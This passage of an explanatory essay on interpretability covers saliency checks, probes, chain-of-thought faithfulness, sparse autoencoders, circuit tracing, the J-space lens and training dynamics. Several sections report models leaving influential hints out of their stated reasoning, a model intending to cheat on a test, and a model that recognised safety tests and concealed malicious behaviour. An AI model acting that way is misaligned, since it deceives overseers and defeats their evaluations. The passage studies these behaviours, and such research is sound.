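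Plain gradients passed both tests, and so did GradCAM, which uses slopes at a late layer to highlight regions of the image. Guided BackProp failed. It works like gradient saliency but discards negative slopes on the way back through the network. Its maps look much cleaner, but they barely changed when the weights were randomized. Adebayo and colleagues compared them to the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in an image without using a trained model.

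After Adebayo and colleagues randomised many of the network's layers, the Integrated Gradients map still showed the outline of a bird, so a person looking at it might have thought nothing was wrong. But the pattern of positive and negative scores lost almost all correlation with the original as soon as the top layers were randomised.

Later work complicated the verdict on Guided BackProp. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a map that highlights it may be correct for a trained network even if an untrained one produces the same map. They built tasks without this problem. In one, each image contained two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided BackProp passed this test because it highlighted both photographs for an untrained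 network but only the espresso for a trained one.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticised the tests for giving higher scores to maps that change more. By that measure, a map of pure noise scores best. Randomising only the upper layers also leaves the lower ones intact, and if the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either. A faithful map should therefore stay partly the same. When Binder and colleagues blurred parts of an image and measured the effect on the prediction, Guided BackProp did substantially better than plain gradients, reversing the 2018 ranking.

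It is also fairly easy to make a method pass the tests. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) did so by modifying existing methods so that the possible labels compete for each pixel. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) presents the tests as a necessary condition that even the most naive explanation method should satisfy. That seems about right for tasks where a trained and an untrained network should produce different maps. Passing shows only that a map depends on the model in some way, which is much weaker than showing that it is faithful.

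### Information a model has and information it uses

Attribution methods score the inputs. A probe instead looks for a concept in the activations, and it has a similar weakness.

Suppose a hypothetical network screens résumés, and its last hidden layer holds two numbers, s, which measures relevant experience, and g, which is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. One version outputs s as the applicant's score, and another outputs s − 0.5g. A probe can read gender perfectly from either version's activations because both contain g, but only the second version discriminates. For a woman with s = 3, changing g to 0 leaves the first version's score at 3 and raises the second's from 2.5 to 3.

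Fel and colleagues use a résumé screener to make the same distinction, which they need in order to apply training penalties to what a model relies on. They note that an outside judge can see that a résumé mentions gender, but not whether the score depends on it. A judge who can run the screener, however, could test this by submitting the same résumé twice with only the gender changed. Names, schools and sports clubs also carry information about gender, and the judge may miss some of these clues. Changing g inside the network covers every clue that acts through g, but would miss a penalty built into s for career breaks.

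A flexible enough probe may also succeed by learning the answers from its training examples, with little help from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for probes that read grammatical categories from a language model's activations. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Random labels have no connection to grammar, so a probe can only memorise them. If a probe does well on the real task and badly on the random one, that is better evidence that the activations already encoded the grammatical categories.

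To find out whether the network also uses this information, researchers remove it and see what changes. If v is a direction of length 1 along which the activations h encode gender, they can replace h with

h′ = h − (h · v)v

which flattens the activations along v and leaves everything else alone. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) applied a repeated version of this to a language model in *Amnesic Probing*. They removed properties such as a word's part of speech and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. How easily a probe could read a property turned out not to predict how much the model needed it.

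Removing a concept is harder than the formula suggests. Suppose the activation along some direction is always 0 for women, and 1 or −1 equally often for men. Both groups average zero, so a linear probe finds nothing, but squaring the activation reveals the gender every time. Fel and colleagues found that in image models, a probe using squares and products of activations could still recover a concept after standard methods had removed it. Removal can also erase too much. If experience and gender are correlated in the data, flattening the gender direction may remove some of the information about experience, which would change the score even if the screener never used gender.

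### Can a model explain its own answer?

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Unlike a saliency map, a chain of thought can affect the answer, because the model generates the answer with that text as input. The reasoning may still omit whatever determined the answer.

Researchers commonly test whether a model's explanation is faithful by asking a multiple-choice question twice, once with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint presumably influenced it, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 openly available reasoning models with 498 questions. When the hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it in about 40 to 90 per cent of cases, depending on the model. A model's training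 method and family predicted this rate better than its size did.

By a keyword count, models acknowledged the hint in about 88 per cent of their reasoning traces but in only about 29 per cent of their final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the influence and then suppress it. But final answers are often short, and a keyword count can't show whether a model suppressed the hint or left it out for brevity.

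The percentages depend heavily on which classifier does the marking. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), three automated classifiers marked the same 10,276 cases and found the reasoning faithful in 74, 83 and 70 per cent of them. For hints in which somebody suggests an answer, two of the classifiers gave 97 and 54 per cent. Most of the gap came from reasoning that mentioned the hint without treating it as a reason. For example, "The professor says B, but let me work it out" mentions the hint but implies that it had no influence, although the test detected one. The choice of classifier also changed the ranking of the models, and one model ranked first under one classifier and seventh under another.

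Because planted hints are artificial, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning in ordinary questions in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They used 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether a certain river in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina and whether the salt flat is south of the river. One model usually answered no to both. It answered the first correctly by comparing hemispheres, but for the second it argued that places on different continents are not south of each other in any meaningful sense.

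Arcuschin and colleagues counted a model's answers to a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model was far more accurate on one version than on the other and its mistakes matched a general bias towards yes or no on that type of question. Between 0.04 and about 13 per cent of pairs met this standard, depending on the model. Probes suggested that the bias was partly present in the activations before the reasoning began. The wording of a question might also affect which facts a model recalls, which Arcuschin and colleagues do not claim to have ruled out completely.

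Models trained to reason at length seem to do better. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that they mentioned influential cues significantly more often than other models. An incomplete chain of thought can also be useful. If a model writes that it intends to cheat on a test, that is worth knowing even if it leaves out its other reasons. But it is dangerous to treat the absence of such a statement as evidence that nothing is wrong.

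### Is a reason for the decision enough?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes settings and instead use models they can understand directly. In a 2019 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, she argued that a separate explanation of a black box cannot be completely faithful, because if it matched the original everywhere, nobody would need the original. An explanation that is right 90 per cent of the time is wrong for one person in ten, who has no way of knowing that it is wrong.

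Rudin also disputes that readable models must be less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful data such as ages and criminal records. One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. A list of three rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well, and anyone, including the defendant, can check such a list for mistakes.

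Where a readable model performs as well as a black box, it is hard to justify the black box. Its owner may prefer secrecy, but that does not help the defendant. The argument is weaker for tasks like interpreting a photograph or drafting a letter, where the inputs are pixels or words and nobody has a short list of rules that works.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, argued that an explanation of a decision should help a person understand it, contest it and change what they do next. A statement such as "you would have got the loan with an income of £30,000" can serve all three purposes, and anyone who can run the model can check it. An auditor can similarly test for discrimination by submitting thousands of matched applications. Judges also explain their decisions when they give reasons for a ruling, and courts and lenders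 have never had to explain the brain activity behind a human official's decision.

This case seems strong for an individual appeal. The two AND networks support it, since an applicant whom both would treat identically has no obvious grievance about which one the lender uses. The case is weaker for an audit, because an auditor can test only the applications they think of and is likely to miss a fault that appears only in unusual inputs, such as the bridge where Pomerleau's steering network failed. Biderman and colleagues suspect that companies' production needs have helped push the study of networks' internals towards compliance-style accounts of single outputs. If they are right, the demand for reasons has drawn attention away from how models come to work as they do.

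Knowing a network's internals is not enough to explain a decision, either. Suppose a researcher, perhaps using sparse autoencoders, has identified every feature in the second lender's model, including heavy debt and short credit history. To explain a particular refusal, the researcher also needs to know which features were active for that applicant and how the rest of the network combined them. Fel and colleagues mention models that encode a correct answer while generating an incorrect one. In those cases, a list of active features would suggest an output the model did not give.

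Even someone who fully understands how a model works must still decide what counts as the reason for its decision. The second lender's model refuses anyone who has either too much debt or too short a credit history, and the applicant has both problems. Fixing only one would not change the outcome, so by that test neither was the reason. Compared with an applicant who has neither problem, each accounts for half of the refusal. Both statements are true of a fully transparent model, but someone still has to tell the applicant that they must fix both problems.

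## How much of a finished model can current tools read?

To show that a training method makes networks more legible, researchers must first know how much they can already read in ordinary ones. For language models, they can read a modest amount, with a lot of work. Current tools can identify many individual features and sometimes trace how they combine to produce an answer. But they leave a good part of every network unexplained, and some of what they find may be an artifact of the tool.

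### Finding features with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. It is meant to undo superposition by rewriting each activation as a combination of a few features from a much longer list. The idea comes from decades of work on sparse coding, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was an early paper applying it to language models. By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers were extracting features this way from models with billions of weights.

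An encoder turns the activation x into a list of feature strengths z, and a decoder uses the list to rebuild the activation. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) gives the standard form:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The columns of W_dec are the features' arrows, as in the toy networks, and the b terms are constants. The list z is often dozens of times longer than x. Training minimises

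L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The squared error penalises a poor copy of the activation, the sum penalises heavy use of features, and λ sets the balance between them.

The pentagon of five features in two dimensions shows why the penalty helps. When only feature 1 is on, the activation is arrow 1. Feature 1 at strength 1 rebuilds it perfectly, but so do the neighbouring features 2 and 5 together, at strength 1.618 each. The penalty is λ for the single feature and 3.24λ for the pair, so training favours the single feature, which is the one that is actually on.

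The penalty can also favour a wrong answer. Features 1 and 3 together produce the same activation as feature 2 alone at strength 0.618. The penalty is only 0.618λ for feature 2, but 2λ for the true description, features 1 and 3. An autoencoder could therefore reconstruct the activation perfectly using feature 2, even though that feature is off.

Many researchers now drop the penalty and keep only the k largest feature strengths, setting the rest to zero. This version is called TopK.

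The features come without names, so researchers label each one by collecting passages that activate it and asking a language model what the passages have in common. They then test the label on other passages. In detection scoring, a language model is given the label and picks out the passages that activate the feature. In fuzzing, it judges whether the words highlighted in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested each label on 100 passages that activated the feature and 100 that did not. For autoencoders with about 32,000 features, the average score was 0.72 out of 1.

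A high score means the label predicts when the feature is active, but the score doesn't measure what the feature does in the model. To find that out, researchers turn the feature up or down while the model runs and check whether the output changes in the way the label implies.

### Tracing an answer through the network

A sparse autoencoder lists the features at one place in a network but doesn't show how they produce later features. A transcoder helps show this by using a sparse list of features to predict the output of a transformer's MLP layer from that layer's input. MLP layers process each token (a word or word fragment) separately.

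Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can contribute to the outputs of their own layer and all later ones. If x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ and y^ℓ is the MLP output there, the feature strengths and the predicted output are

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ), ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{ℓ′≤ℓ} W_dec^{ℓ′→ℓ} a^{ℓ′}

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others alone. The loss again combines reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty:

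L = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ^ℓ − y^ℓ‖² + λ Σ_ℓ Σᵢ tanh(c ‖W_dec,i^ℓ‖ aᵢ^ℓ)

The tanh function levels off, so the penalty mostly depends on how many features are active and hardly increases when a strong one gets stronger.

Putting these features in place of the MLP layers gives a replacement model. To study a particular prompt, researchers freeze the attention layers, which move information between tokens, in the pattern that the original model used. They also add an error term at each layer to make up whatever the features missed. The replacement then gives exactly the original output, and within it the features affect one another in a simple way. The influence of feature s on feature t is

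A_{s→t} = a_s × w_{s→t}

where a_s is the strength of s and w is the total weight of the paths between them. Suppose a "Texas" feature has strength 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, and a "say a capital" feature contributes another 1. The input to "say Austin" is 4 × 0.5 + 1 = 3. If its threshold is 2.5, it needs both contributions to switch on. An attribution graph is a diagram of these influences for one prompt.

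Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. They asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. The graph contained two routes to this answer. In one, the model first identified the state, with "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". In the other, "Dallas" features promoted "Austin" directly, as a memorised link between the two cities would.

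The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues then tested the original one. When they turned down the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they turned down the features for naming a capital, the model gave words that were not capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered Sacramento. They had settled the labels and groupings before measuring these effects, so the results are good evidence that the model used the intermediate step.

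The Dallas example was one of the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate, subjectively, that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they think they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. A trained analyst can usually get the overall picture from the graph for a single answer in one or two hours, and follow-up experiments take longer.

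Part of the trouble is the error terms. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest transcoder had 30 million features and a reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent, so roughly a fifth of what it was trained to reproduce remained unexplained. The error terms have no labels and no incoming connections, so an analyst who reaches one can trace the computation no further. In a small 18-layer model, the error was about 11.5 per cent. Without error terms or frozen attention, that model's replacement chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. (Ameisen and colleagues had left out the easiest tokens, so it might have done better on ordinary text.)

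The features may also produce the right output through a different mechanism from the original model's. Ameisen and colleagues perturbed the replacement model and the original in the same way and compared the effects one layer later. The effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones), but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. The graphs also don't explain why attention moved information from one token to another.

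*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy network whose workings were already known, that a cross-layer transcoder can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that give the same outputs. Common sparsity penalties favored this replacement. Ameisen and colleagues compared two graphs of the same prompt and found that the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps long with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. Shorter paths are easier to read, but some may be short because the method skipped steps that the model takes.

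Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, hosts replications and extensions of the attribution-graph work by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other organisations. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids training a replacement network, though it still only approximates the original weights. It replaces a weight matrix W with the product AB of two matrices that are mostly zeros, so each intermediate unit connects a few inputs to a few outputs. When it replaced single matrices, the method matched a transcoder's fidelity with less than 1 per cent of the data and found circuits with fewer connections. It worked on one matrix of a 27-billion-parameter model and, after some further training, on all 48 attention and MLP matrices of the much smaller GPT-2 Small.

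### The words a model is disposed to say

Other tools translate activations directly into words. At the end of a transformer, a matrix W_U turns the final activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this matrix to activations from earlier layers, as if they were final. It works well near the end of the network but poorly in earlier layers, because they encode information differently.

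Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, and here it gives the rate at which each number in the final layer changes when a number in an earlier layer rises. The researchers averaged these tables over a thousand prompts, for each position t and every position t′ from there onwards:

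J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The norm function rescales the activations, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activations tend to make the model output, either immediately or later.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered 8 when asked to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. In the middle layers, the lens showed "spider", a word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Each word has its own direction in activation space, and when the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. They repeated the test on 50 two-step questions with randomly chosen substitute concepts. The answer changed to match the substitute in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and 70 per cent with both Sonnet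 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

In the layers where the lens works, about 25 of these word directions are usually active at once. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that can be formed by combining a few of these directions. It never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the model's activations, but it had a large influence on what the model could report. In one experiment, they asked the model to think of an item from a category and name it. They then replaced either the part of the item's representation inside the J-space or the part outside it with the corresponding part of another item's representation. Swapping the inside part, which held 6 or 7 per cent of the variance, put the substitute item among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the outside part.

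Much of what the model does seems not to depend on the J-space. When researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while Sonnet 4.5 was processing a Spanish passage, the model identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Suppressing the ten strongest word directions at each position reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero in its heaviest form, but barely affected tasks such as judging whether a text was positive or negative.

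The lens can reveal the intermediate steps in some kinds of reasoning, but it misses most of the activity that supports routine work. It also has trouble with concepts that take more than one token to name, and its results for roughly the first third of the network are mostly noise. Some link between the lens and the model's output is inevitable, because the method selects directions for their effect on words. Changing the answer to the spider question is stronger evidence, since "spider" is not the answer. The main tests all used Anthropic's models, though *J-Space*, an explainer published on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model.

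### Asking another model to describe the activations

Labels and lenses produce words or short phrases, but researchers can also train a language model to describe activations in whole sentences. In one such method, LatentQA, they insert activations from the model they are studying into a second model, the reader. They fine-tune the reader, which means training an existing model further on a narrower task, using questions to which they know the answers. They can then ask it about activations whose content they do not know.

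The reader model's answers are hard to trust because they may come from its own knowledge. Suppose the activations show only that a text mentions Dallas, and the reader is asked which state capital the model under study is representing. The reader might answer Austin from its own knowledge of geography, even if the other model has not yet linked Dallas to Texas. That answer would sound like a report on the other model's reasoning, and might well match that model's eventual output. Flexible probes have the same weakness, as do the language models that simulate people in tests of explanations.

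One way to check whether a reader uses the activations is to give it activations from an unrelated text. If its answers hardly change, they do not come from the activations. Another is to plant a concept that the reader could not guess from the text. Gurnee and colleagues tried this with Sonnet 4.5 reporting on its own activations, without a separate reader. They told the model that somebody might have implanted a thought, then added the direction for a single word, such as "lightning", to its activations. The model named the planted concept in most trials.

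When the researchers planted no thought but began the model's reply with a claim to have detected one, its most likely next word was "elephant". The lens had already shown "elephant" while the model was reading the prompt, so the word may not have been a guess. It is therefore difficult to tell from the answer alone whether a model is guessing or reporting something in its activations.

### Do the features belong to the model?

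Paulo and Belrose trained two sparse autoencoders on the same layer of a language model with 160 million parameters, using the same data in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed. The researchers paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other, choosing the pairs to maximise overall similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's. Only 42 per cent of the features met this threshold.

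The figure fell to 30 per cent for autoencoders with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, a model with eight billion parameters. On the small model, training more autoencoders only slowly increased the share of features with counterparts. With nine autoencoders, about 35 per cent of the features in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight.

Some of the unshared features had excellent labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored about 0.87. Its partner in the other autoencoder responded to characters inside larger words. Someone who had trained only the second autoencoder would have had no reason to suspect that the legal feature was missing.

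The autoencoder's design affects how serious this problem is. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with the sparsity penalty than with the newer TopK method, and more after longer training. Larger autoencoders had less overlap. Ameisen and colleagues reduced the unexplained error in their transcoders by adding features, but doing so may also make the list of features more dependent on chance.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a partial defence of autoencoders. Across several models and types of autoencoder, they found that the features that reappeared in new training runs accounted for most of the autoencoders' ability to reconstruct activations and preserve predictions. The unstable features had little effect individually, and most responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text. Some instability also arises because different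 runs describe the same underlying structure with different features.

A model might encode the hour as a position on a clock face. One autoencoder could represent that position with three arrows pointing to 12, 4 and 8, and another with arrows pointing to 2, 6 and 10. The nearest arrows from the two sets are 60 degrees apart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so Paulo and Belrose would count none of them as shared, even though both sets describe positions on the same clock face. Gerasimov and colleagues demonstrated this kind of ambiguity in an artificial model whose true features they knew. Their reply is reassuring for anyone who wants to know which regions of activation space matter, but less helpful for treating each labelled feature as a real part of the model. Features with little individual effect could also still matter together.

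Labels can score well even when the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They labelled 100 sampled features from each autoencoder and scored the labels. In many settings, the trained and random models had similar scores, especially the larger models. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random numbers in place of each token, and the scores fell to about chance.

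A likely reason is that language itself is sparse. Most words are absent from most passages, and a random network can carry this pattern through its layers without learning anything. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests that they were more abstract, while features in the random models tended to stay tied to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues argue that high average label scores cannot show that a trained model's features are more than artefacts, but given this difference they don't claim that every feature is one. They recommend routine comparisons with random networks and better measures of abstraction.

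Interventions provide a further check. A random network can't name the capital of Texas, so none of its features could pass the test that changed Austin to Sacramento. Researchers who claim that a new training method has made models more legible would need such evidence too. If they relied on label scores alone, they should at least report the scores for an untrained copy of the model and for several autoencoder seeds.

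### Complete accounts or useful tools?

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues raised the hope of listing every feature in a model, which might let someone check, for example, that the model would never lie. Researchers now disagree about whether to keep pursuing this goal. Barez and colleagues use the term "ambitious interpretability" for work towards complete mechanistic understanding. Researchers in "pragmatic interpretability" develop safety interventions and judge them by proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the problems people care about.

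The seed results favour pragmatism because they cast doubt on whether there is a single correct list of features to find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder's features are a useful way to divide up activation space, not a complete list of what the model uses. Tools that read only part of a model can also find important information. Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in the J-space during safety tests, apparently because the model had recognised that it was being tested. When they removed these words from the J-space, the model sometimes showed malicious behaviour that it had otherwise concealed. An auditor can use that information without explaining the other 90 per cent of the variance.

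When a tool can read only part of a model, failing to find something does not show that it is absent. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned rhymes in about half of the poems they studied. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have missed the plan. An auditor looking for a plan to deceive would face the same uncertainty. Proxy tasks do not remove it, since they can only test for faults that somebody has thought of. Lindsey and colleagues say that if their methods found no problems in a model, this would be only very modest evidence that it was safe.

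An auditor who only needs to catch some faults can reasonably use existing tools, but guaranteeing that a model has no hidden faults would require a much more complete account of how it works. It is unclear whether anyone can produce such an account for a large model trained in the usual way. Lindsey and colleagues found that even simple prompts involved mechanisms that only an overwhelmingly large graph could describe faithfully. If the mechanisms are that complicated, better tools may not be enough, which is a good reason to look at how training produces them.

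## What does watching a network train reveal?

Researchers usually apply sparse autoencoders, lenses and attribution graphs only to the final checkpoint. With checkpoints from throughout training, they can also see what the network learned first, and whether a circuit appeared before or after the ability it is supposed to explain. They can also go back to an early checkpoint, change something and resume training from there, which they can't do with only the finished model.

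### A network whose learning has a formula

For most networks, the only way to find out how training will go is to run it. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied a network whose training they could calculate instead. It has two layers of weights and no thresholds, so it only multiplies and adds. A single layer could compute the same functions, but it would learn them differently.

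Saxe and colleagues break the training data into separate patterns, each linking a combination of inputs to a combination of outputs. A pattern's strength, s, measures how strongly the two go together. (The patterns come from the singular value decomposition of the input-output correlation matrix, and the strengths are its singular values.) If the data list the properties of living things, a strong pattern might separate animals from plants, and a weaker one might separate birds from fish.

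Let a and b be the network's weights for one pattern in the first and second layers. The network represents the pattern with strength u = ab. With very small steps, and time measured in units that depend on the step size, gradient descent changes the weights at the rates

da/dt = b(s − ab), db/dt = a(s − ab)

Each weight's growth depends on the size of the other. When both are near zero, neither can grow quickly, even though the error is at its largest. As they grow they speed each other up, until ab gets close to s and there is little error left to correct. If a and b start out equal, then

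du/dt = 2u(s − u)

and u follows an S-shaped curve. Starting from u₀, it reaches half of s at time

t = (1/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1)

With a starting strength of 0.001, a pattern of strength 3 reaches the halfway point at (1/6) ln 2999, or about 1.33. A pattern of strength 1 takes until (1/2) ln 999, or about 3.45. For a network learning both patterns at once, the formula gives:

| Time | Strong pattern learned | Weak pattern learned | Squared error left |
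|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.1% | 9.99 |
| 1 | 12% | 0.7% | 7.98 |
| 2 | 98% | 5% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 100% | 29% | 0.51 |
| 4 | 100% | 75% | 0.06 |
| 5 | 100% | 96% | 0.002 |

At time 2, the network has almost learned the strong pattern and has barely started on the weak one. By the end it has learned both, and the function it computes doesn't show which came first. A network with one layer would end up with the same function, but its equation is du/dt = s − u, so starting from zero it would reach the halfway point for every pattern at the same time, about 0.69.

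The formula assumes uncorrelated inputs and starting weights that keep the patterns from interfering with one another. In simulations, Saxe and colleagues found that it was still a reasonable approximation for linear networks with small random starting weights and for a network with a nonlinear activation function. They warned that the match with the nonlinear network probably depended on the task. *Neural networks* (2023), a review, notes that deep linear networks also reproduce some features of how children learn concepts, such as gradually dividing broad categories into finer ones.

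Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, report that many solvable models learn in this greedy way, and that smaller starting weights, more layers and noisier gradients all strengthen the tendency. But some networks hardly change internally as they train. In one experiment that they reproduce, a network with 200 hidden units learned to imitate one with three. Multiplying the larger network's output by a small number made its weights grow and line up with the directions of the three units. With a large number, the weights barely moved, though the loss still fell. Checkpoints from that second run would reveal very little about how the network came to represent its task.

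### Simple statistics first

Larger and more realistic networks also seem to learn simple patterns first. An image classifier learns the differences between the average images of each class, then how pairs of pixels vary together, and only later more complicated relationships. Barez and colleagues call this a distributional simplicity bias.

Language models go through similar stages. Given "salt and", a model might predict "the" very early in training, because "the" is common everywhere. A little later it might predict a word that often follows "and", and later still "pepper". Biderman and colleagues cite a study in which models' predictions matched the frequencies of single words first, then pairs, then triples, across several sizes and architectures. The order in which language models learn words mostly follows how often each word occurs, whereas for children it also depends on things like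 how concrete the word is.

Simplicity itself may not be what matters. Biderman and colleagues suggest that networks may just learn common patterns first, and that common patterns in nature, or in the data people collect, tend to be simple. They also mention an unexplained result from OpenFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Its early checkpoints produced something close to the final shape flattened into fewer dimensions, as if the model were learning one spatial dimension at a time. This looks like a simplicity bias, but nobody knows which theory it supports or whether anyone could have predicted it.

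This order of learning helps legibility a little. A table of word-pair frequencies describes much of what a language model does very early in training, and researchers can then look for what later checkpoints add. However, most of the model's usefulness comes from those later additions.

### The sudden arrival of induction heads

A language model usually predicts the end of a passage better than the beginning, because it has more earlier text to use. Researchers call this use of earlier text in-context learning. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) described a circuit that performs a simple version of it and watched the circuit form during training.

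The circuit consists of two attention heads in different layers. An attention head is a part of an attention layer that selects earlier tokens and copies information from them. Take the sequence A B C A B, where each letter stands for a token. The head in the earlier layer copies into each position the identity of the token before it, so the position holding C also records that B came before it. When the model reaches the second B, the head in the later layer, called the induction head, attends to the position holding C because it follows a B, and raises C's score as the next token. The circuit works even on random sequences the model has never seen, so it can't be a memorised list of phrases.

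Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a passage than at the 50th. Early in training the difference was below 0.15 nats. It then rose abruptly to about 0.4 nats, so the model gave the correct token roughly 1.5 times as much probability late in the passage as near the start. This happened between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, perhaps 1 or 2 per cent of the way through training for the large models. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a small bump there. Single-layer models, which cannot form this two-layer circuit, did not go through the change.

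The models' predictions changed as one would expect from the circuit. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, they got better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had appeared, but worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

None of this proves that induction heads caused the improvement. Perhaps the models were learning to combine their layers in some more general way, which made induction heads possible along with several other things. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture to make the circuit easier to form. An attention head chooses a position by comparing what it is looking for with a list of numbers, the key, that the position supplies. In the modified models, each head h could blend the key at position j with the key at the position before:

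new k_j = σ(α_h) k_j + (1 − σ(α_h)) k_{j−1}

Here σ(α_h) is a learned proportion between 0 and 1. A position can now supply the previous token's key without an earlier head, so the circuit needs only one layer. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier in training.

Studying only a finished model cannot provide this kind of evidence. Barez and colleagues point out that ablating an induction head at the end of training shows only that the model depends on it at that point, not that its formation produced the ability. But the evidence is much stronger for small models than for large ones. Olsson and colleagues had only 15 checkpoints for each large model and did not ablate the largest ones, and they describe that part of their case as correlational.

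Later work has complicated this account. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) trained small transformers on a controlled task and again found that the sudden fall in loss coincided with the formation of induction circuits. First-layer heads contributed directly to the output at earlier checkpoints, but by the end of training, cutting that direct connection lowered accuracy only from 99.99 to 99.98 per cent. According to Barez and colleagues, the study also found that many individual heads became induction heads gradually, and that their combined effect produced the sharp change. Models can also rely less on the circuit once they have memorised a task in their weights.

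### Grokking, and a circuit that formed in advance

In 2022, Power and colleagues reported that small transformers could reach perfect accuracy on their training examples, keep failing on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly start getting them right. They called this grokking. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what was happening inside one such network.

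Their network added numbers the way we add hours on a clock, but with 113 hours instead of 12. For example, 100 + 30 gives 17, because 130 is 17 more than 113. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest, using weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. The network soon got all the training pairs right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), when it rose to nearly 100 per cent.

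The finished network turned out to do trigonometry. It places each number at an angle on a circle, where going past the top brings you back to the start, and adds two numbers by adding their angles. For an angle of w per unit, the network represents a as cos(wa) and sin(wa), does the same for b, and combines them using identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

It then gives each possible answer c a score that is approximately a weighted sum of

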